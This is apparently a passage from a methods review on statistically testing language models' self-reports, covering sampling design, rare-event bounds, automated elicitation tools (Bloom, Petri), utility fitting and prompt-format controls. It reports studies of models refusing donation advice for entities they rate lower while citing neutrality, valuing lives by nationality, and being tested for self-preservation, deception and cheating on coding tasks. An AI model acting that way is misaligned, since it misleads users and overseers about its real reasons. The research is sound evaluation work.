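| 20 | 50 | 0.00450 | 0.00012 | 0.068 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.00045 | 0.00012 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00012 | 0.014 |

The first design uses as many samples as the last but has almost five times the error. A researcher who used it and treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.014 instead of 0.068. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the correction for it. The correction multiplies the naive variance by the design effect, $1 + \rho(m-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers to the same situation and $m$ is the number of answers per situation. Here $\rho = 0.09/0.21 \approx 0.43$, so with 50 repeats the design effect is 22, and the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

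For a fixed number of responses, then, the average is most precise with one response per situation and as many situations as possible. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic, but it assumes that new prompts take no effort to obtain. That is often false for dispositions, because a good scenario may take a person an hour to write and check. Some questions also require repeated responses to the same situation. If a model gives opposite answers in two situations, a researcher with only one answer to each can't tell whether the model is undecided in either situation or firm in both. And if a self-report concerns a fixed list of situations, the choice of situations adds no noise, so only repeats make the average more precise.

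Which source of noise is larger depends on the behavior. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger, so averaging over repeats made small differences much easier to detect. But all of those data came from tests of correctness. Prediction noise seems smaller in the advice scenarios of Taubenfeld and colleagues, where models seldom changed their recommendations between repeats. In such cases, a tenth repeat adds almost no information. A pilot run of perhaps five repeats on each of 30 situations would show whether a behavior is this stable.

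A pilot can also guide how to use the rest of the budget. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing found that differences between items produced about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After a pilot of 30 items, the best plan was to add the remaining 170 items first and then vary the wording of the prompts. This roughly halved the error compared with asking each question three times.

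Other methods adapt to results as they come in. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) bound the error using disagreement between runs of the same task, so the intervals are narrower when the runs agree. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The adaptive method in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) keeps sampling prompts whose rates are still uncertain. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it had tried only 51% of the prompts after an average of two generations per prompt. Its estimate for the other half came entirely from its starting assumptions, which is a reason to sample every situation once before adapting.

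Situations can also be related. Miller recalculated the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, by treating each passage as one cluster. The result was three times as large as the naive standard error. Scenarios that a language model writes by varying a template have the same problem, so 50 variants of ten templates should count as ten clusters. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for reliable clustered errors at about 50 clusters. The same reasoning applies to models when the claim is about models in general. With panels of 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Most studies of self-reports use panels of about that size, often with several models from the same company.

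### Rare behavior

When a behavior never occurs in the sample, the measured rate is 0 and the standard error formula also gives 0, which wrongly implies that the behavior is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against these error bars for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points, and uses a 20-question tool-use benchmark as an example. Miller recommends the same formula but assumes a large number of questions, so the two disagree less than the title suggests.

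For zero events there is a simple exact bound. It is the highest rate at which $n$ trials would still have a 5% chance of showing nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an event doesn't occur in 20 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%. So if a model reports that it gives way to objections 0% of the time and doesn't give way in 20 trials, the results are consistent with its report, but also with giving way once in every seven or eight objections.

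Pooling trials across conditions gives a tighter bound, but only on the average rate. If a researcher runs 20 trials in each of 24 conditions and sees no events in all 480, the upper bound on that average falls to 0.6%. A rate of 14% in one condition and zero in the other 23 gives an average just under 0.6%, so the pooled result does not rule out a serious problem in a single school subject. It is even weaker evidence about untested conditions. If the researcher picked the 24 at random from a larger class, and about 12% of that class showed the behavior every time, the sample would still have a 5% chance of including none of those conditions.

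Much larger numbers of queries in actual use make these gaps important. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives each query its own probability of a harmful response. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Suppose one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold. A test of 100 queries will include no such query 99% of the time, while 50,000 user queries will include at least one over 99% of the time. The method estimates $F$ this far into its tail by fitting a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the test queries.

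*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query produces a behavior to forecast the risk across many more queries. The forecast depends on future queries resembling those in the test. A developer can instead search deliberately for prompts that produce the behavior, but may find only cases too rare to come up in use, or miss the behavior by searching in the wrong place. One confirmed case refutes a self-report of "I never do this" but not "I rarely do this", because a search doesn't estimate a rate.

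### Generated value conflicts

Few researchers can write 1,000 situations by hand, so large studies use language models to generate them. The largest such set comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had three models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also rewrote each request to favor one value or the other. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had over 410,000 scenarios, of which they counted 300,000 as clearly distinct.

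Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it) and scored every model's response on it. In over 220,000 scenarios, at least two models differed significantly, and in over 70,000, responses differed widely across most of the models. Claude models more often favored ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency.

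With so many situations, the sampling error of an average is tiny, and a researcher could use such data to check a model's statement about which values it puts first. But the averages describe generated conflicts, not the requests that users send. Zhang and colleagues calculated the priorities only on scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, which leaves out those where they all behaved alike. Dangerous biological and chemical requests are scarce in the set because the generating models often refused to write them. Each model's score on a scenario comes from one response, so some of the apparent disagreement between models may be variation that also occurs between responses from the same model.

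### Automated elicitation

Generated scenarios can also be conversations. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that starts from a written description of a behavior. One model devises scenarios, a second plays the user and simulates any software the tested model can use, and a third scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. The researchers measured four behaviors, including self-preservation and the encouragement of users' delusions, in 16 models. For each model and behavior, they generated three suites of 100 conversations. Each suite had new scenarios and new answers, so the spread between suites reflects noise from both. This spread was mostly small.

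They also ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores hardly varied in scenarios that nearly always or nearly never produced the behavior, but varied widely in those with middling averages. The formula $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, predicts this pattern, so borderline scenarios need the most repeats.

To validate Bloom, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten odd behaviors and compared each altered model with the original. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that self-promotion was a native disposition: the original model already promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

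The rate still depends on the model that plays the user. In a test of whether the model grows steadily more enthusiastic, the altered and original models differed by about six points on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but by one point when GPT-5 did. Each conversation also continues until the behavior appears or the turns run out, so the result is the chance that the behavior occurs at least once under sustained effort to produce it, whereas a self-report about a typical reply describes a different quantity. Researchers also can't assume that generated scenarios can replace a particular existing test. When Blandfort and Pawar tried such substitutes, the behavior they measured correlated only 0.14 with the original rates.

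Petri, another open-source tool that Anthropic launched, covers more behaviors in less depth. Its scenarios start from short written instructions called seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with each of two auditor models, which play the user, and had three judge models score every transcript. That produced 1,086 scores per tested model from only 362 transcripts, which cover at most 181 independent situations. Anthropic advises readers to compare scores between models and not to interpret their absolute values, because these depend on how many seeds give the behavior a chance to appear, a mix it calls "largely arbitrary". The scores can therefore test whether one model deceives users less than another, but not whether a model deceives them 2% of the time.

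The latest version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers adapt the auditor and the tested model separately. Anthropic has passed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also maintains the current form of Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* comes with over 20 ready-made behaviors and runs its generated scenarios through Petri's auditor and judge. By default, the auditor in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* can roll the conversation back and try another approach when the tested model resists. This helps show whether a behavior is possible, but it discards some of the refusals that a rate should include. Researchers who want to measure a rate can switch rollback off.

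Simulated conversations may also look artificial. An add-on to Petri called Dish runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and code for tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks. A measure of how easily the transcripts could pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is some reassurance about one behavior, though most transcripts could still be told apart from real ones.

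### Records of real conversations

Records of actual use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and kept the 308,210 whose answers required judgment rather than mainly facts. Claude models then listed the values that the assistant's replies expressed, without any person reading the conversations. This produced the list of 3,307 values from which Zhang and colleagues later drew their pairs.

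Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and transparency in 17.4%. The assistant strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0%, mostly when users sought harmful or unethical content. Because the sample is so large, the standard error of the 3.0% figure is only about 0.03 percentage points, and labeling errors matter much more. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the extracted values they checked, which is accurate enough to measure a value as common as transparency. But some undesirable values, such as "amorality", appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30, and a few wrong labels could change such a count substantially.

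The sample covers one week and one family of models, and 91% of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To protect privacy, the researchers removed details that occurred in only one or a few conversations, so the rarest behavior is missing. Auditors also can't use the method before release, when they might most want to check a self-report.

A more basic difficulty is that users choose what to ask. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often when giving relationship advice, so that value would appear more often overall if more users asked for such advice, even if the model stayed the same. The records also lack a control condition and a second answer to the same message. Developers can get both by building test sets from past queries, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests, and running each query again in new conversations, with and without the feature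 they want to study.

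## Inferring preferences and decision weights from many choices

Researchers can check a language model's self-report of how often it does something by counting how often it does it. Other self-reports describe a decision weight, such as caring more about an apartment's size than about the commute, or a preference ranking, such as preferring to see one charity funded over another. Researchers can't observe weights or rankings in a single response, so they have to infer them from many choices, using a statistical model of how preferences lead to choices.

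### Decision weights from pairs of options

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model weighs size against commuting time when it recommends apartments. The researcher writes many pairs of apartments, with sizes from 40 to 100 square meters and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes, and asks which apartment in each pair is better. To put the attributes on a common scale, the researcher divides the difference between apartments A and B on each attribute by that attribute's range:

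$$d_i = \frac{a_i - b_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

Logistic regression assumes that the chance of choosing A depends on a weighted sum of these differences:

$$P(A) = \sigma(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, and the $\beta$s are the decision weights. Two pairs are enough to estimate them. In the first pair, A is 30 square meters larger and the commutes are equal, so $d_1 = 0.5$ and $d_2 = 0$. If the model picks A 82% of the time, then $0.5\,\beta_1 = \ln(0.82/0.18) \approx 1.5$, and the weight on size is about 3. In the second pair, the sizes are equal and A's commute is 25 minutes longer. If the model picks A 27% of the time, then $0.5\,\beta_2 = \ln(0.27/0.73) \approx -1$, and the weight on commuting time is about −2.

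These weights predict choices the researcher hasn't observed. If A is 30 square meters larger and 25 minutes farther away, the sum is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, so the model should pick A 62% of the time. If it picks A 90% of the time, the effects of the two attributes don't simply add, and no pair of weights will describe the model's tendency well.

In practice, most pairs differ on every attribute, and software finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Precise estimates require many choices. If the researcher draws each attribute's values evenly from its range and a typical choice is split about 70 to 30, each weight has a standard error of roughly 0.75 after 50 choices and 0.5 after 100. Even with 100 choices, the weights of 3 and −2 would be too imprecise to show that size matters more.

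The weights also depend on the range of each attribute. A self-report that size matters one and a half times as much as commuting time matches weights of 3 and −2. If the commutes had ranged from 10 to 110 minutes, the same preference would have given commuting time a weight of −4, making it seem more important than size. A model can't report a weight correctly without information about the range that weight refers to.

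If the model is perfectly consistent and always picks the apartment with the higher weighted sum, weights of 30 and −20 fit its choices at least as well as 3 and −2. The researcher can then estimate the ratio of the weights but not their absolute size, and needs a further assumption to keep the estimates finite.

When outcomes are uncertain, choices reflect beliefs as well as weights. Suppose a model recommends a medical scan whenever a researcher estimates the probability $p$ of an illness to be at least 20%. If $M$ is the weight the model gives to missing the illness and $F$ the weight it gives to an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile when $pM > (1-p)F$. If the model shares the researcher's estimates, the 20% threshold implies that $M$ is four times $F$. But if the model puts the probability at 50% for a patient at that threshold, the two weights are equal. In *Can Revealed Preferences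 Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask the model for its probabilities along with its decisions, then estimate the weights that best explain the decisions. The stated probabilities are also self-reports, so any error in them carries over into the estimated weights.

### Reports of instilled and native weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can report their decision weights. They wrote 100 contexts, each with a character and a type of purchase. In one, the model chooses as Jason Bourne between two central vacuum systems that differ in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose length and filtration. They assigned random weights to the five attributes in each context, then fine-tuned the models on 50 choices per context that followed those weights. The weights did not appear in the training data.

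Plunkett and colleagues then used logistic regression on the models' choices to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In new conversations, they asked the models to rate these weights themselves, from −100 to 100. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After a second round of fine-tuning, on examples of correct reports, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.75 in contexts left out of that round. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people in similar tasks is about 0.80.

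The models could not have achieved these results through common sense, because the instilled weights were random. A model that assumed Bourne would want a quiet vacuum system would be wrong about as often as right. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because each report came from a new conversation. As noted earlier, fine-tuning may still have produced the choices and a matching self-description together.

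Plunkett and colleagues next measured native weights. They wrote 100 new contexts, such as Jean Valjean choosing between two cereals, and did not train the models on any choices in them. Each model made 100 choices per context, from which they estimated its weights as before. The models' reports of their weights correlated with these estimates at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. After they trained the models on correct reports about the original 100 contexts, the correlations rose to 0.71 and 0.70. The 95% interval for the overall gain was 0.21 to 0.35, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

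The accuracy of the native reports is harder to interpret, because common sense could now produce it. Nearly everyone prefers a quiet vacuum system to a loud one. A model that knows this will probably choose the quieter system, and will also state that noise counts against a system, without any access to how it made the choice. Knowing which attributes are good and which are bad can be enough for a high correlation. Suppose that half of the weights are positive and half negative, and that their sizes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. If a model reports the right direction for a share $q$ of the attributes and the same size for all of them, the expected correlation is

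$$r = 0.87\,(2q - 1)$$

The correlation is about 0.46 when 77% of the directions are right and about 0.71 when 91% are right. On these assumptions, GPT-4o could have matched its measured scores even if its reports contained no information about which attributes mattered more.

Given the same arithmetic, the correlation may have improved even if the model learned nothing about its own decisions. A model asked "how heavily" it weighted noise might answer +80 to mean that noise mattered a lot, when the scoring requires −80 because more noise makes a system worse. Training on correct reports would teach the model this convention, and could also teach it how large the reported numbers usually are. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection, and they call the training "introspection training" only because the prompt tells the model to introspect. Comparing the model's reports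 with a different model's guesses about the same weights, or with guesses about a typical AI agent's weights, would help show how much of the accuracy comes from general knowledge.

The choices also reflect the models' associations with the characters. GPT-4o might pick a plain cereal for Jean Valjean because it associates him with poverty, and it might recommend something else to an ordinary user. Its report can still accurately describe the weights behind that choice, but those weights are not evidence of how it chooses for itself. Plunkett and colleagues used characters partly because post-training may have taught the models to deny having preferences of their own. They later ran similar experiments without characters and described the results as similar.

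The models in the native experiment had already learned random preferences for 100 other characters through fine-tuning, which could have affected how they chose and reported in the new contexts. The native weights therefore belong to these fine-tuned models rather than the ones OpenAI released.

It is also unclear whether Plunkett and colleagues measured the choices again after the self-report training. For the native experiment, they describe one set of choices, made before that training. They say fine-tuning left the native weights unchanged, and their statistical notes refer to weights estimated from choices both before and after the training, but they don't compare the two for the native contexts. If the training also changed the choices, a report could match the old weights and misdescribe the model that produced it. The safest design would repeat the 100 choices on the trained checkpoint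 and compare its reports with the new choices.

### Utilities from choice frequencies

Regression on attributes requires options that share attributes. A pet parrot and a national carbon tax have none in common, but a researcher can still ask which of them a model prefers. To rank such outcomes, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and lets that number vary randomly from one choice to the next. The utility of outcome $x$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

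$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the difference, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose a model prefers $1,000 to a kayak 84% of the time. Since $\Phi(1) = 0.84$, their mean utilities differ by one unit, where a unit is the standard deviation of the difference. If the model also prefers the kayak to a parrot 84% of the time, and the utilities of all three outcomes vary equally, the money's mean utility is two units above the parrot's. The model should then prefer the money to the parrot 98% of the time, because $\Phi(2) = 0.98$. A researcher can test this prediction by repeatedly asking the model to choose between the two. If such predictions keep failing, the choices don't reflect a single ranking and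 the utilities mean little.

The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so a utility of 1.3 has no meaning by itself. Researchers can compare a self-report only with the order of the outcomes' utilities or the relative distances between them.

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 chat models and 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They described two outcomes, asked the model which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which was too many to test, so the researchers began with a random selection and fitted the utilities. To focus on comparisons where the ranking was least certain, they then added pairs of outcomes whose estimated utilities were close and which had appeared in few comparisons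 so far.

They found that larger models had more coherent preferences. For example, the largest models formed cycles among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* repeated the procedure and again found coherent preferences in every model tested. These preferences were broadly similar across models, so a model might be able to report its own accurately using only general knowledge about AI systems.

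Each pair of options has to appear in both orders, because models sometimes choose by position. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled "A". It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns this pattern into a 50% preference, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted other choices better, which supports their interpretation. But averaging also hides the model's habit of picking the first option, which would lead it to give the same recommendation every time to a user who always lists the cash first.

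Some conclusions depend on much more than the choices themselves. To find how a model trades off different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

They then calculated how many units of one good have the same utility as a given number of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked outright. That denial would not be clearly false, because the size of the exchange rate depends on the slope of the curve. If two goods have the same slope $a$ and their curves differ in height by $\Delta b$, the exchange rate is $e^{\Delta b/a}$. With a shallow slope of 0.1, a height difference of only 0.23 gives a tenfold exchange rate. On the scale from the kayak example, a model with that height difference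 would choose one good over the other 59% of the time when the quantities are equal. If it claimed to be nearly indifferent, it would be roughly right about its choices between equal quantities but badly wrong about the exchange rate. Researchers therefore have to specify which of the two the claim is about when they define the target quantity.

A more basic concern is that these choices have no consequences. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people give when asked, from revealed preferences, which they show through their actions. Mazeika and colleagues class their own main method as stated. A utility function fitted to such answers summarizes thousands of small self-reports. If a model's general statement about what it values agrees with this summary, the model is consistent in what it states but may still act differently.

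Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions that didn't offer two options, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. They compared each answer with the utilities of the possible answers. The largest models named the highest-utility outcome more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore carry over to free-form answers to some extent, but the models were still answering hypothetical questions about what they would prefer.

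### Predicting behavior in a different task

Consistent choices within one task show that a model applies some stable rule there, but not that the rule affects its behavior elsewhere. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a control experiment in which five leading models put 36 names in alphabetical order, both two at a time and as a full list. The two orders correlated at 0.999 or higher because the question gave the models a clear rule, not because they favor names that begin with A. A model asked which charity does the most good might also apply a rule that has no influence on anything else it does, such as repeating a reputation from its training data.

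A preference is more likely to be a disposition if it predicts behavior in a different task, because the second task doesn't repeat the question's wording, answer format or rule. The second task also tests what many self-reports imply. If a model reports favoring one organization, a user may want to know whether it gives biased advice or works less hard for the others.

Slama and colleagues began by measuring preferences among 72 entities of one type (they don't say which type). They asked the models which of two entities has "the most positive impact on the world", for all 2,556 pairs, five times each and in both orders. They used the answers to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Every entity started with the same score, so its final score depends only on how many comparisons it won. The models also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list, and this ranking correlated with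 the Elo order at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

They then measured behavior in tasks with no instruction to act on a preference. In the first, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities should get the money. In the second, a user asked how to divide $100,000. The researchers also measured refusals by counting how many attempts it took to get a usable answer to the first request. In the third, the models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test, for a user who promised to donate any winnings to a particular entity. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the preference scores. For refusals, a positive number means that the model refused more often when the entities had lower preference scores.

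| Behavior | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending one of two entities | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Refusing to recommend | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Refusing reading questions | no refusals | no refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |

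The donation advice matches the preferences almost perfectly, but it is the least demanding test. Asking which entity does more good is very close to asking which one deserves a donation, and in both cases the models were given two names and told to reply with only one. The preference scores agreed less well with the models' own rankings of the entities by impact, which used the same question as the preference prompts but a different format. Some of the agreement with the donation choices may therefore come from the shared format.

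The refusals are more informative because the preference question doesn't mention refusing. All five models refused to give donation advice more often for entities they had rated lower, and pairs of two low-rated entities produced disproportionately many refusals. The reasons they gave rarely reflected this. Model B cited neutrality in 92% of its refusals, and Models C, D and E mostly replied that the decision was a personal one. One such reply would give a user no reason to suspect a preference, which becomes visible only when researchers compare refusal rates across entities. In the reading task, the models were sometimes more candid. When Model E said it was refusing because it did not support the entity, the entity was almost always one of those it liked least. But Model C also objected to cheating more often when it liked the entity less, although the user's request was otherwise the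 same.

Accuracy on the reading questions depended much less on the preferences. Slama and colleagues had decided in advance that significant positive correlations in two of the five models would count as weak evidence, and they found such correlations in two. The effects were also tiny. Model C's correlation was 0.64, but its accuracy ranged only from 88.9% for the entities it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most. The correlation measures how closely the order of the entities by accuracy matches their order by preference, regardless of the size of the differences. With 9,427 questions per entity, even very small differences can produce a stable order. If Model C reported that it tries equally hard whoever benefits, it would be slightly wrong, but the error would hardly matter to a user.

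The researchers also tried longer tasks in which the models could use tools and search the web. They ran 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 security exercises from Cybench, five times for each of a model's five favorite and five least favorite entities. They found no significant differences between the two groups, but each model had only 1,325 GAIA runs and 400 Cybench runs per group. If the runs were independent and about half succeeded, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench, so an effect as small as the one on the reading questions would have gone unnoticed.

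Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect on performance. Training to be helpful may lead models to do their best for every user, which would suppress the influence of their preferences. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data, strong enough to settle a choice between two names but not to affect the work. If helpfulness training suppresses the preferences, they should have more influence in models with less of that training, whereas shallow associations should have little influence in those models too. Under either explanation, a self-report such as "I prefer this organization" could still be true, but a user could infer only a limited amount from it.

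Strategic games show a similar gap between stated preferences and behavior. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two estimates of how much models care about a partner's payoff, the environment and inequality. One estimate came from the single-decision questions that economists and psychologists use to measure such concerns in people, and the other came from choices in the games. Every model gave the environment a high weight in the questions and a much lower one in the games. The weight on the partner's payoff was also lower in the games, and the weight on inequality was close to zero in both. A model that said it cared little about inequality would be right by either estimate, but if it said it cared a lot about the environment, only its answers to the questions would support that. More samples from either task would make the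 estimates more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

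## Separating the model's tendency from the wording and format of the question

Researchers can infer a preference from a model's choices only if the model responds to the content of the options, but it may respond to their labels or positions instead. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked language models to pick any one of several arbitrary labels, such as ZK, MP, RV and QT, and told them that the labels had no meaning. One Cohere model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever RV appeared in the list. Grok 3 picked the first label in all 50 of its answers, whichever label that was. If a researcher had attached these labels to four charities and always listed them in the same order, both models would have seemed to have a favorite charity. The researcher would then have judged a model's truthful report of having no favorite to be false.

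### What each control removes

Researchers can detect such habits by changing the form of a question while keeping its meaning.

| Control | What changes | What it removes or shows |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of the question | Effects of particular words |
| Swapped order | Which option comes first | A habit of choosing by position |
| Changed labels | The letters or numbers attached to the options | A preference for a label |
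| Reversed items | Which answer expresses the trait | A habit of agreeing, or of choosing one end of a scale |
| Option to abstain | The model may answer "equal" or "it depends" | Choices made only because the format requires one |
| Exact repeat | Nothing | How much answers vary anyway |

Averaging a model's answers over both orders of the two options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, largely cancels habits of choosing by position or by label. But option A usually comes first, so swapping the contents of A and B can't show which habit a model has. To find out, researchers also need to list B before A or use other labels.

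These controls can change the apparent direction of a disposition. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the errors of language models that moderate content. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items. After the researchers swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", it wrongly flagged 33%. With the original letters and a reworded policy, it wrongly flagged 49%. On another benchmark, Gemma-2-9B flagged too much with the original letters (26% false alarms and 6% misses) and too little with the swapped letters (4% false alarms and 46% misses). If Gemma reported that it was an overcautious moderator, the accuracy of that report would depend on which letters the researchers used. The results for Qwen2.5-7B changed much less, so researchers can't assume the same correction for every model.

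Questions with known answers show how strongly an option's position can affect a model's choice. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They presented each pair in both orders and also asked the opposite question, such as which river is shorter. A model that uses its knowledge should change its answer when asked the opposite question, while a model that picks by position will name the same river. Of the three superficial cues they tested, order had the largest effect in every model. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in its favored position. Knowledge of the actual figures mattered more in the largest models than in small ones.

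An exact repeat is necessary because some answers change even when the prompt does not. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions with known answers, then repeated them with new labels. It scored 39 both times, but 11 answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so the new labels accounted for roughly seven of the 11 changes. Across 18 model versions for which the researchers requested temperature 0, reordering the options changed about 8 more answers per 100 than an exact repeat did. The excess was about 17 in a separate group of ten versions and below 1 in a group of 13 run with default settings. The average score can therefore stay the same while individual answers change, which matters when a self-report concerns one particular choice.

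Paraphrases are harder to control than order or labels, because rewording can change a question's meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied whether models protect a living being before an object, for example when a spaniel and an unframed watercolor are both left out in the rain. Its paraphrases had to keep the setting, the numbers, the physical states and the order of the options, without adding hazards or moral rules. Across 262 matched prompts, rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in any of four models.

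Researchers disagree about how much an acceptable paraphrase may change. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends varying anything irrelevant to the quantity of interest, including the output format. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing requires keeping the answer format fixed, because a new format may measure something else. For dispositions, Messing's stricter rule is a safer starting point, since Huang and Zhang found that answer format affected how closely the model rankings for two kinds of objection agreed. A researcher can then test format separately. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free-form and multiple-choice versions of questions about preferences that the given information left undetermined. The results differed significantly in about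 half of the comparisons.

### Prompt sensitivity in early and current models

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews the early evidence that small changes to prompts have large effects. In one 2024 study, formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Another 2024 study gave GPT models moral dilemmas and reported humanlike preferences, such as saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg later relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of those preferences reversed.

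Newer models are still sensitive to wording and format, though the size of the effect depends on the kind of change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased questions from popular benchmarks and added typos, extra spaces and quotation marks, without changing the correct answers. Average accuracy fell by up to about 21%, and a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful change to individual words or spacing lowered its score by 6.5 points on average, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

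Romanou and colleagues also attributed up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to changes in the prompt. They call this share an upper bound because they ran each version only once, so it includes answers that would have changed on an exact repeat.

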